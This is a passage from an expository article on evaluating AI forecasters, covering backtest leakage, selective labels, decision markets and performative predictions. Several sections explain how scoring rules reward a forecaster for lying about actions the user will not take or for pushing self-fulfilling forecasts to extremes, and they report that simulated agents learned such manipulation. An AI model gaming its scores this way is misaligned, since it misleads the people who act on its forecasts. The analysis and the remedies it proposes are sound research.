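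Chai and colleagues tested the trained models on realized outcomes. They first trained a 35-billion-parameter model on example transcripts, from which it learned to condense its notes regularly and continue from the summary. They then added the graded rewards, using two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. The table gives the Brier scores.

| Forecaster | ForecastBench, 229 questions | Polymarket, 126 questions |
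|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| After example transcripts | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| Then graded rewards with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| Then graded rewards with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Market price | not given | 0.134 |

The PPO version beat every other AI system compared on both sets, including GPT-5.5 and models many times its size. But on Polymarket, most of the improvement came before training with graded rewards, and GRPO then added only 0.002. All the Polymarket questions came from a single week, so the smaller differences could easily be luck. The PPO version was right on all 26 forecasts it made with at least 90% confidence, but a forecaster that was right 89% of the time would also get all 26 right about once in 20 tries.

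The method also depended on the note-taking system. When Chai and colleagues trained the original model on graded rewards without that system, PPO worsened its Polymarket Brier score from 0.221 to about 0.238, while GRPO improved it to about 0.162. Their main comparison includes no model trained on realized outcomes, so it can't show whether grades are a better reward than outcomes.

Chai and colleagues base their argument for grades partly on 150 forecasting attempts by advanced AI systems on 30 open Polymarket questions. Attempts with an identifiable error in the research or reasoning predicted the right outcome about as often as attempts without one. They conclude that outcomes can't reveal faulty reasoning. But the same finding could mean that the faults they looked for have little effect on accuracy, in which case penalizing those faults would do little to improve the forecasts. Thirty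 questions are too few to tell which explanation is right.

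## Testing on past events

A developer can test a forecaster without waiting for outcomes by using events that have already resolved. In a backtest, the developer picks a forecast date in the past, gives the forecaster only information from before that date, and scores its answers immediately. The developer can test every new version of the system on the same questions and compare many versions in a week.

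The answers count as forecasts only if the forecaster knows nothing about the outcomes that wasn't public on the forecast date. An outcome can become public long after the event. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, asked AI models, as of 1 July 2026, whether the first estimate of British economic growth for April to June would exceed 0.6%. The quarter was over, but the statistics office didn't publish its estimate until 13 August, so the question was fair.

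Many backtests break this rule through leakage, which can come from the choice of questions, the documents the forecaster searches or its training text.

### Questions that reveal their answers

A common flaw in backtests is that including a question can reveal its answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains this with an analogy in which a time traveller from 2035 asks whether anyone will find alien life before 2040, and says the answer is already known. The answer must be yes, because in 2035 nobody could yet know that it was no. Similarly, in 2021 it was reasonable to ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a backtest run in 2025 could include the question only because she had died.

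This is the deadline bias that affects question queues, but here a forecaster that knows the test date can also deduce the answer. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 dataset by Danny Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way. One asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In a dataset by Zhengwei Tao and colleagues, the share was at least 10%. A forecaster with a Brier score of 0.200 on ordinary questions and a perfect score on these would average 0.192 if they made up 3.8% of the test and 0.180 if they made up 10%. The larger improvement, 0.020, is twice the gap between the scores of the forecasters who gave rain 70% and 80%.

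As with a question queue, the remedy is to leave out any question whose deadline falls after the test. Even careful benchmarks can miss this. FABench, by Wang and colleagues, includes only Polymarket questions that had resolved by 16 September 2026. One of its questions is whether GPT-6 would be released by 30 September, which by 16 September could have resolved "yes" but not "no".

### Questions written from later news

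Prediction platforms supply too few questions for some purposes, so developers use language models to write more from news reports. But news mostly covers things that happened. A dataset by Hui Dai, Ryan Teehan and Mengye Ren, for example, includes a question about whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this beforehand, and a forecaster that recognises that such questions come from news reports will answer "yes". Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, though they acknowledge that this judgement is subjective.

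They also trained a small 2021 language model to answer the dataset's questions without any news. It got over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right, when guessing would get 50%. On questions from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold, the same method got only 55% and 59%. The wording of the news-based questions therefore contained strong clues. Wang and colleagues report that in OpenForesight, another news-based collection, over 40% of the selected questions contained the answer before the developers edited them.

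Adding similar questions with the opposite answer removes some of the clues, but the questions can still be oddly specific. A better method is to use calendars and news published before the forecast date to find events that were still undecided. FABench mostly does this, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the language models that wrote some of its questions had access to the outcomes.

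A backtest can also omit questions that would have been sensible at the time. If a company closes early in 2025, journalists stop writing about it, so nobody generates a question about its revenue later that year, even though someone could have asked it in 2024 and the answer would be zero. Financial researchers call this survivorship bias, and it can reverse a ranking. Suppose 10 of 100 companies close within a year. A forecaster who correctly gives each a 10% chance of closing gets a better Brier score than one who says 0%, 0.09 against 0.10. If the backtest leaves out the ten that closed, the forecaster who said 0% scores better, 0 against 0.01.

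Companies also revise their accounts. Enron drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases no longer include the original figures. In a backtest of Enron's collapse that used such a database, the forecaster would see figures that investors had not seen at the time.

### Search results from after the forecast date

Many backtests let the forecaster search the web and rely on the search engine's date filter to exclude later pages. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this filtering on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions. For each question, they collected around 100 pages that supposedly predated its opening and had a language model rate how much later information each page contained.

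| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with information from after the cutoff | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one major leak | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41% | 55% |

Some pages had changed since publication. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023. Other pages were old articles with new headlines in the sidebar, and one page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. A page can also leak the outcome by omission. For example, a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that runs to 2025 and mentions no war shows that there was none by 2024.

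El Lahib and colleagues then had a language model forecast 93 of the questions. Its Brier score was 0.244 without any documents, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages containing major leaks. Nearly all the apparent benefit of searching in this experiment therefore came from leakage. The effect is probably smaller in an ordinary backtest, because the researchers chose questions for which at least one page revealed the answer and gave the model the leaky pages without the clean ones.

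Removing pages with later information doesn't stop later events from affecting how a search engine ranks the rest. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic. A search for "jan 6" before 2020 brought up an article on how the United States counts its electoral votes. The articles could all be old, but today's search engine ranks them using associations that formed later. Filtering can also remove evidence that belongs in the test. If an article first predicted the wrong outcome and its publisher later corrected it, deleting the page means the forecaster doesn't see a misleading report that it would have seen at the time.

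### Training cutoffs

A language model may also have learned the outcome during training. Developers usually publish a training cutoff, the date at which the model's knowledge is supposed to end, and testers use questions that resolve after it. But the cutoff may apply only to the main training text, not to the human feedback the developer collected afterwards.

A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 responded that it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They note that this isn't conclusive, because newspapers had discussed a possible November meeting in October and the model could have guessed the day. Telling a model to ignore information from after a given date doesn't work. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models can't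 reliably judge which of their knowledge was available by that date.

Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a margin of a few months after the stated cutoff. The model's release date is a safer limit, provided nobody adds newer facts to its system prompt. When a test includes several models, the margin has to start from the latest cutoff among them. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, left out six months of questions and treated those resolving from 30 June 2025 as new to every model. Yet they list later cutoffs for three of their four Claude models, including January 2026 for Sonnet 4.6. Over 40% of the questions they treated as new to Sonnet 4.6 resolved before its cutoff.

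FABench's forecast date, 1 July 2026, falls shortly after the stated June cutoff of one of its models, Claude Opus 5.5. Without any documents, Opus was the most accurate of the eight models that Wang and colleagues also tested with search. Its training data may have included outcomes, or it may only have included more recent news than the other models had, which is legitimate.

### Measuring leakage and adjusting scores

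The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff, and assumes that better scores on the earlier questions mean the model remembers the answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, showed that this check can't distinguish memory of outcomes from fresher background knowledge. They gave five models ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, and split the questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061 Brier points relative to the crowd's forecasts. None could have memorised the answers, but their background knowledge was more outdated for the later half.

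If a model's Brier score on questions from before the cutoff is 0.15, its score without leakage could be anything from 0.15 upward. Test results alone can't narrow this range, even with more questions, so Zhang and Stadie use one of two outside references.

One way to detect leakage is to check whether a model's error jumps at its training cutoff. The model's background knowledge goes out of date gradually, but its memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff, so a sudden jump in error there indicates leakage. This test measures leakage only near the cutoff.

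The second is a control model that can't have seen any of the outcomes but whose knowledge ages in the same way. Suppose the audited model's Brier score worsens from 0.15 before its cutoff to 0.21 after it, while the control's worsens from 0.18 to 0.20 on the same questions. Ageing accounts for 0.02 of the audited model's change, and the other 0.04 is leakage. The adjusted score is the measured pre-cutoff score plus the leakage, 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.19. The result depends heavily on the control, because a control too weak to benefit from recent knowledge would make the leakage look too large.

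Even a vague memory of the outcome can improve a score considerably. Suppose a model would forecast 40% without the memory and the event happened, for a squared-error loss of 0.36. If the memory moves the forecast halfway to 100%, to 70%, the loss falls to 0.09, a quarter of its previous value. In general, moving a forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome multiplies the loss by (1 − w)².

To validate their methods, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of one model on the same text, plus invented news documents about 988 resolved questions. Only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. The two copies had about equal Brier scores on questions whose documents the researchers had left out. The copy that saw the outcomes improved its score by about 0.01 with one document per question, 0.04 with sixteen and 0.063 with sixty-four. The improvement was largest on the hardest questions.

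The average gain was 0.024, but the jump at the cutoff was 0.052. Part of the difference arose because 83% of the stated outcomes were "no". The model learned to favour "no" in general, so it did worse on the later questions, where "yes" was more common. A jump therefore reveals contamination, but adding the full jump to a score can overcorrect it.

Zhang and Stadie then tested widely used models. They found significant jumps at the models' own cutoffs for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on programming problems, but only for GPT-5.5 on forecasting questions. They compared GPT-5.5's backtest with forecasts that related models had made before the outcomes were known, and found a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with a 95% interval from 0.057 to 0.124. That is nearly twice the improvement that Chai and colleagues got on ForecastBench by adding graded rewards with PPO. But only 60 of the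 questions fell before the cutoff, and a comparison with other companies' models gave a jump of 0.034, which was not significant. Five other models compared with a control showed no significant leakage, but the smallest effects the method could reliably detect were roughly 0.05 to 0.10. Zhang and Stadie don't add 0.078 to GPT-5.5's score, because an adjusted score is justified only when the evidence covers the whole backtest.

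### Leakage between training examples

Developers can also train models on past questions, but the answer to one question can reveal the answer to another. For example, if a model is trained on the result of a general election and then asked who will win the primary of the winner's party, the first result gives away the second. Sorting the questions by date prevents this case but creates a subtler problem.

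Suppose a developer writes twelve questions as of 1 January, one about each month of the year, and trains a model on them in order. By the time the model reaches the December question, it has learned what happened up to November. The question is still dated 1 January, but the model is forecasting only one month ahead. It gets little practice at long-range forecasting and is rewarded for remembering the latest outcomes. Paleka and colleagues would like a way to penalise this memorisation, but they don't offer one. Collecting all twelve forecasts before the first update would avoid the leak, but only for one pass through the questions.

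Keeping training outcomes out of the final test is easier. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained on events that opened and closed between June 2025 and February 2026, tested on events that opened and closed from March to May, and dropped any that crossed the boundary. But each event has several forecast dates, so within the training set, learning from one forecast could still reveal the answer to the next forecast for the same event.

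### Frozen document stores

The safest source of documents is a frozen store, a collection of pages saved before the forecast date. FABench's store holds about 20 million news pages. These are saved copies, so they can't contain later edits. The search ranks them using only words in the store, so a page's later popularity can't affect its ranking. Ye and colleagues also use a large news collection, but they date articles mainly by the pages' own date information, which El Lahib and colleagues found unreliable.

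A frozen store can't supply pages that nobody saved. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) criticises frozen replays for this reason and lets forecasters search the live web through a filter. But that filter is given the answer, and Wang and colleagues point out that it once hid a legitimate award prediction because it was correct. FABench also adds live pages, but its filter, a language model, is given neither the question nor the answer. It withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages.

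Filters still miss some leaks. *OracleProto* (2026) audited 10,000 search results that had passed the filter and found that 137 stated later facts. At that rate (1.37%), a forecaster that saw 50 results would have about a 50% chance of seeing at least one leak if leaks were independent, though many of the leaked facts would be irrelevant to the question. On FABench, the frozen store alone produced about four-fifths of the improvement from searching, so most of that improvement can't have come from leaks in live pages.

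### What only live forecasts can show

A live forecast rules out leakage of the outcome, because the outcome doesn't exist yet. It also tests the complete system, including today's search engine, on the questions that users currently ask.

Live testing is also unavoidable for long-range forecasts by new models. To test a one-year forecast fairly, the developer needs a forecast date after the model's cutoff and an outcome a year later. If the cutoff was last month, the developer has to wait about eleven months. Cutoffs have been moving closer to release dates, so backtests of the newest models increasingly cover only short-range questions.

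Paleka and colleagues recommend live tests for any final claim about a forecaster's ability. Developers can still use backtests to reject poor versions early, then test the best remaining version live.

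## When only the chosen action's outcome is seen

Live testing still leaves out some outcomes, no matter how long it runs. A lender learns whether someone repays only if it approves the loan. A hospital gets a biopsy result only for the patients it sends to biopsy. A patient either has an operation or doesn't, so nobody sees both outcomes. Machine learning researchers call this the selective labels problem, and medical statisticians have studied a version of it, verification bias, since at least 1978.

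### Scoring only the approved loans

Suppose 200 people apply to a bank for loans. The bank approves all 100 who have a long credit history, and 10 of them default. Of the 100 with no credit history, 50 would default if approved. Loan officers interview this second group and approve only the 20 applicants who impress them, of whom 2 default.

Two forecasters see the credit histories but not the interviews. One correctly gives people with a history a 10% chance of default and people without one a 50% chance. The other gives everybody a 10% chance.

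| | Approved loans | All applicants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 120 | 200 |
| Defaults | 12 | 60 |
| Brier score of "10% or 50%" | 0.117 | 0.170 |
| Brier score of "always 10%" | 0.090 | 0.250 |

On the approved loans, the forecaster that always says 10% has the better Brier score and perfect calibration, because the interviews removed most of the applicants who would have defaulted. If the bank trusted this record, dropped the interviews and approved everyone, its default rate would rise from 10% to 30%. Courts have the same problem with bail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

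Selection can even reverse a ranking. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, studied three models trained to predict from electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) who would get a stent or bypass within 10 days. The training data came from patients whom doctors had sent for catheterization, an invasive test. Each model's score was the chance that it ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among catheterized patients. Among untested patients, they scored 0.381 to 0.478 at predicting major heart problems within 30 days, worse than guessing.

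An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease that doesn't show on an ECG, whether their ECG is normal or not. Another 30% of the patients with abnormal ECGs have a disease that does show. Doctors test nearly everyone with an abnormal ECG, so about 40% of those tests find disease. They test few patients with normal ECGs, choosing mostly those with worrying symptoms: 60% of those who have the hidden disease and 5% of those who don't. The odds of disease among the tested patients with normal ECGs are then

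(0.10 / 0.90) × (0.60 / 0.05) = 1.33

which is a probability of 57%. A model trained on tested patients would learn that a normal ECG is more dangerous than an abnormal one. Among untested patients with normal ECGs, only about 4% have the disease.

The real drop in scores may partly reflect the different outcome used for untested patients. But when Schubert and colleagues trained models on types of heart disease that show clearly on an ECG, those models still scored 0.680 to 0.709. A model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.310. Selection therefore probably explains much of the failure.

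### Why honest conditional forecasts can lose

When a user chooses between actions, the forecaster can influence which outcome the user sees. Suppose action A succeeds with probability 0.6 and action B with probability 0.1. The user asks for a conditional forecast of each, meaning the probability of success if the user takes that action. The user then takes the action with the higher forecast and scores only that forecast.

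| Report for A | Report for B | Action taken | True chance of success | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | A | 60% | 0.24 |
| 0% | 10% | B | 10% | 0.09 |

The forecaster gets a better score by lying about action A, and nobody finds out because the user never tries A. The Brier score is strictly proper for each action, but if an outcome has probability p, an honest forecast has an expected loss of p(1 − p). The forecaster therefore scores better when the user takes the action with the more predictable outcome. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Decision Scoring Rules* that a forecaster would get a perfect score for an action certain to end badly.

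Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the user always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats success and failure alike can solve this problem. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) reviews their result and proposes a different solution, in which competing forecasters play a zero-sum game.

The same problem affects decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. These run a separate prediction market on each action's outcome and cancel the bets on the actions not taken. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind two-fifths. The last trader agrees about wind but believes the chance for solar is only one-third.

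The market pays traders for improving on the previous forecast. If the trader only corrects the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing because they didn't improve the wind forecast. If the trader also falsely claims that wind is certain to fail, the company chooses solar, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 of a point for the correction. The company then has a one-third chance of profit instead of two-fifths.

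### Randomizing the choice

The user can restore honesty by choosing each action a with some positive probability φₐ and dividing the score by φₐ. If sₐ is the expected score of the forecast for action a when the user takes it, the forecaster's overall expected score is

Σ φₐ × (sₐ / φₐ) = Σ sₐ

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster can't gain by changing them. Its expected loss is the same as if the user took every action and scored every forecast. Suppose the user takes the action with the better forecast 98% of the time and the other action 2% of the time. Honest reports for A and B have an expected loss of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. Reporting 0% for A and staying honest about B raises it to 0.60 + 0.09 = 0.69.

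Chen and colleagues prove that a market can guarantee a strict incentive for honesty only if every action has a positive probability of being chosen. If the user never takes some action, two forecasters who disagree only about that action expect the same score from any report. The same report is then best for both, so at least one of them has no strict reason to be honest. Chen and colleagues compare the user to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will prepare for every question only if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to questions that are less likely to be marked.

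Traders don't need to know the probability of each action being chosen, as long as they trust that none is zero. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, show how to run such a market with ordinary-looking contracts. A winning contract on action a pays 1/φₐ dollars instead of $1, where φₐ is the probability of choosing a. If that probability is 2%, the contract pays $50.

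The method also works in simulations with learning programs. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) rewarded several programs, each with different information, for forecasting the results of two actions. When the system randomized its choice of action, the programs quickly learned to report accurately. When it always took the action with the best forecast, they learned to manipulate it, although the decisions were often surprisingly good. The programs were far simpler than language models, but the result shows that manipulation can arise from training alone.

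Randomizing makes scores much noisier. If the user takes B 2% of the time, each score for B is multiplied by 50. If B succeeds after a forecast of 10%, the loss is 0.81 × 50 = 40.5, more than a hundred times the expected total of 0.33. If B's true chance of success is 10%, distinguishing a forecast of 10% from one of 20% takes about 280 outcomes of B, and therefore about 14,000 decisions.

The user must also sometimes deliberately take the worse action. In 1,000 decisions, 20 people would get B, and about 2 of them would succeed instead of 12. If success means survival, honest scoring would cause about ten extra deaths. Lowering the probability of B to 0.2% would reduce that to about one, but then B's scores would count 500 times as much. A bank could reasonably accept the equivalent loss in money and approve at random a few applicants it would otherwise reject. Doctors randomize in clinical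 trials when they don't know which treatment is better, but here A has a much higher forecast chance of success.

Randomizing only when the forecasts are close would be easier to defend, but a forecaster could then keep action A out of the random draw by giving it a very low forecast.

### Using variation that already exists

Doctors and loan officers already make different decisions about similar cases, so a developer may not need to randomize. Inverse-probability weighting can use the probability of the action taken, just as it uses the probability of staying in contact when some patients drop out of contact. The weighting is reliable only if the records include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and if every kind of case had some chance of each action.

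The bank fails the first condition. It approved one in five applicants without a credit history, so each approved applicant should count five times. The 2 observed defaults then become 10, but the true number is 50, because the officers used interviews that aren't in the data. Recording the interviews may not help, because if officers never approve anyone who interviews badly, there are no outcomes to weight for those people. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) likewise argues that standard corrections often fail even when the records include everything relevant.

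*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between decision-makers. If a court assigns cases to judges at random, a lenient judge will release some people whom a strict judge would have detained, and the court sees what those people do after release. This method accounts for factors that the judges noticed but nobody recorded. It doesn't help with people whom every judge detains.

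When the missing outcomes can't be estimated, a developer can still calculate how much they could change the scores. Anywhere from none to all of the bank's 80 rejected applicants might have defaulted, so the Brier score of the forecaster that always says 10% could be anywhere from 0.058 to 0.378 across all 200 applicants. The other forecaster's score is exactly 0.170, because it gave all the rejected applicants 50%, which scores 0.25 whether or not they default. The forecaster that always says 10% scores worse if more than 28 of the 80 would have defaulted. The developer only has to judge whether the number is above 28, and can take into account that the officers rejected these people because they seemed risky.

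Another option is to ask experts what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody could observe whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, often because doctors had withdrawn life support. Weighting is hard to justify here because decisions to withdraw it depended on the same judgements about recovery that the model is meant to support, and perhaps on things doctors noticed but didn't record.

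For each of these patients, three to five experts estimated the chance of recovery if treatment had continued. Models with similar discrimination on the known outcomes gave quite different probabilities for the unknown ones. Training a model to agree more closely with the experts generally made it less accurate on the known outcomes. These results show that the known outcomes alone are not enough to choose between models. Shen and colleagues don't treat the experts' estimates as the truth, so they can't determine which model is right about the patients with unknown outcomes.

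### Scoring something other than the chosen outcome

A user who always wants to take the best action can score forecasts of something they will observe whichever action they take. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, describe a company choosing between two products. The company has its own noisy signal about a product's prospects, perhaps from market research, and keeps it secret. It asks forecasters to predict the signal, scores their forecasts against it, and uses those forecasts to choose a product.

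In their simulations, the signal was right two-thirds of the time. If a product would succeed with probability p, the chance of a favourable signal is then

(2/3)p + (1/3)(1 − p) = (1 + p)/3

This is 53.3% for a product with a 60% chance of success and 36.7% for one with a 10% chance. The company can convert these figures back into chances of success, but an error of one percentage point in forecasting the signal becomes an error of three points in the chance of success. The company also has to know how reliable the signal is, and the forecasters' information must relate to the signal only through the product's prospects. Otherwise, forecasters could score well by predicting the quirks of the company's market research.

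A user could instead pay the adviser a share of the result. An adviser who owns 1% of a project wants it to succeed and will recommend the best action. Oesterheld and Conitzer show how to obtain a forecast as well, by offering shares at a range of prices. Suppose a share pays $1 if the action succeeds, and the user offers shares at every price from zero to $1, spread evenly. An adviser who buys all those priced below r pays r²/2 in total and receives r if the action succeeds. If the true probability of success is p, the expected profit is

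rp − r²/2

The expected profit is highest at r = p, so the adviser's purchases reveal the probability. It is then p²/2, or 0.18 for A and 0.005 for B, so the adviser also recommends A. When the outcome y is either success (1) or failure (0), the profit is half the difference between y and the Brier loss. A developer can therefore create the same incentives by giving the forecaster one point for each success and subtracting the Brier loss. Othman and Sandholm's result doesn't apply to this score because it doesn't treat success and failure alike.

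The method has limits. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that when there are more than two outcomes, a scheme that always rewards the best recommendation can reward honesty only about the average value of the result, and not, for example, about the chance of a disaster. The user learns nothing reliable about the actions the adviser didn't recommend. The score also no longer measures only forecasting, because an adviser with easy cases will earn more than an equally good one with hard cases.

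All this assumes that the adviser has no other interest in the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a weather forecaster who gains if the mayor moves a ceremony indoors, because a relative owns a banquet hall. The mayor can add a payment that cancels out this interest, but only if the mayor knows how large it is.

### Conditional and causal questions

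Even with an honest conditional forecast, a user may not know which action to take. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if an action happens, written P(Y | X). This can differ from the causal probability, written P(Y | do(X)), which is how likely the outcome would be if someone made the action happen and changed nothing else beforehand. For example, patients who have emergency heart surgery may die more often than patients who don't, because they are sicker to begin with. A hospital that mistook this difference for the effect of surgery could make care worse.

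FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* gives a political example. The company, which sells AI forecasts, asked Claude Opus 5 about a US law pausing the training of the most advanced AI systems. The model gave a 62% chance of an AI disaster causing over $1 billion in damage if the law passed by the end of 2026, and 8% if it did not. It gave the law only a 1.5% chance of passing, and reasoned that Congress would act so quickly only after a severe shock, which would also make a disaster more likely. It did not think the pause itself would cause disasters. Both numbers could be excellent conditional forecasts and score well, but they would badly mislead a senator who used them to decide how to vote.

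If a coin toss determines the action, the action carries no information about the circumstances, so the conditional and causal probabilities are equal. Randomizing the choice therefore solves this problem and also removes the incentive to lie. Without randomization, a forecaster has to separate cause from correlation by reasoning, and its score may not show whether it succeeded.

One approach is to include the circumstances in the condition, for example by asking how the economy will do after an election for each combination of winner, earlier growth and war. Alexander notes that ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, far too many for people but manageable for an AI system. The answer is causal only if the circumstances included cover everything important that affects both the action and the outcome. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has studied how well it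 works.

FutureSearch instead tells its system to imagine advising the decision maker and to forecast each option as a separate hypothetical. It limits the method to cases in which one specific person supplies the context, will make the decision soon and can't easily reverse it. Grant decisions fit these conditions better than decisions about laws do. The company says its system's reasoning looks like that of a good human adviser, but it reports no test of the causal forecasts against outcomes.

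### What AI systems can do in replayable worlds

There is little evidence on how well AI systems answer either kind of question about the real world. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The systems did not seem to fully understand the concept of a conditional question. The institute is preparing a new test.

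Causal forecasts are easier to test in Freeciv, because researchers can change one thing in a saved game and then play both the changed and unchanged versions. Each version has an outcome, so researchers can score forecasts for both. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) switched a civilization's government to a republic in one experiment and gave it 500 gold in another. They told nine language models about the change and asked for new forecasts. Each model's new forecasts were, on average, closer than its original ones to what happened in the changed game.

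These were small pilots. As a check, the researchers also gave Claude Opus 4.5 a condition that changed nothing, and its Brier score stayed about the same, at 0.165 against 0.169. When the condition was the switch to a republic, the score was 0.360. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model responds to the change itself and not just to the word "if", but a much worse score does not show that it responds well.

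Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran a larger test with eleven models and 475 Freeciv worlds. They made eleven kinds of change, such as adding money or altering a civilization's personality, and compared each changed game with an unchanged one. Their measure of predicted effects is

1 − (total error in the predicted effects / total size of the real effects)

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one that always predicts no effect scores 0. If a change adds 10 cities and a model predicts 25, the score is 1 − 15/10 = −0.5.

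In the main setting, all eleven models scored below zero, ranging from −0.65 to −0.08 (Claude Opus 5), so they would have done better by predicting no change. Ten of the eleven were better than chance at predicting whether a quantity would rise or fall. But when they got the direction right, 17% to 35% of their predictions were more than twice the real effect. They also changed their forecasts about as much after edits that should have had little or no effect as after other edits. Chance differences between the two branches limit the best achievable score to about 0.39, but they can't explain scores below zero.

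Lack of knowledge about the game seems to be part of the reason. GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60 on its own and +0.13 with extra tools and a manual describing the game's rules and patterns from other worlds. Models may have learned more about how interest rates affect unemployment than about how gold affects a Freeciv civilization, so the results could understate their ability on familiar subjects. The test also didn't include the strongest models released since, such as Claude Fable 5.2.

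Skill at ordinary forecasts predicted some of the causal results poorly. GLM-5.3 was the best at forecasting quantities in unchanged games and second best at forecasting the size of effects, but eighth of eleven at forecasting their direction. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues had four models advise an AI player. Compared with letting the player review its own plan, advice from Kimi K3 lowered the player's score by an estimated 0.66 points, while advice from GPT-5.6 Sol raised it by 1.40, even though Kimi K3 was better at ordinary forecasts. The experiment had only four advisers and 36 worlds, so it is weak evidence about which skills make advice useful.

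## When the forecast changes the outcome

Conditional forecasts influence events through the action a user chooses. An ordinary forecast can also change the probability of its own event because people read it. If a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast that a bank will probably suffer a run, readers may rush to withdraw their savings and cause one. Researchers call such a forecast performative, unlike a rain forecast, which doesn't affect the weather.

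Let f(q) be the probability of the event once the forecaster has announced q. The announcement is a fixed point if f(q) = q, meaning the event is as likely as announced after people have reacted to it. An honest forecaster who anticipates the reactions would announce a fixed point.

### How proper scores reward influence

Suppose f(q) = 0.1 + 0.8q. The only fixed point is 50%. The expected Brier loss still has one part due to chance and one due to misreporting, but the forecaster can now affect both:

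f(q)(1 − f(q)) + (q − f(q))²

| Announced forecast | Resulting probability | Loss from chance | Loss from misreporting | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 70% | 66% | 0.224 | 0.002 | 0.226 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.148 | 0.006 | 0.154 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.100 |

Announcing 100% makes the event 90% likely. The ten-point overstatement adds only 0.01 to the expected Brier score, where lower is better, while making the event more predictable than a coin toss lowers the score by 0.16. The honest forecast of 50% has the worst expected score of all possible reports. Announcing 0% would score as well as announcing 100%, so a forecaster can improve the expected Brier score by pushing the event in either direction. The log score has the same problem in a milder form. Announcing about 96% or 4% gives the best expected log score, and announcing 96%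 makes the event 87% likely.

The error is smaller when the forecast has less influence on the outcome. Suppose announcing 70% makes the event 70% likely, and each extra point in the forecast raises the probability by a fifth of a point. The best report under the Brier score is then about 77%, which makes the event about 71% likely. When the event's probability is a linear function of the forecast and the best report is not 0% or 100%, that report differs from the resulting probability by the function's slope times the report's distance from 50%.

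Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a bank-run example with three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%:

f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)

The forecaster gets the lowest expected Brier loss, 0.054, by announcing that a run is certain, which makes a run 94.6% likely. The honest announcements of 10% and 90% both have an expected loss of 0.09. Even an honest forecaster must choose between them, and so choose whether the bank will probably survive or probably fail.

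### No honest forecast, or several

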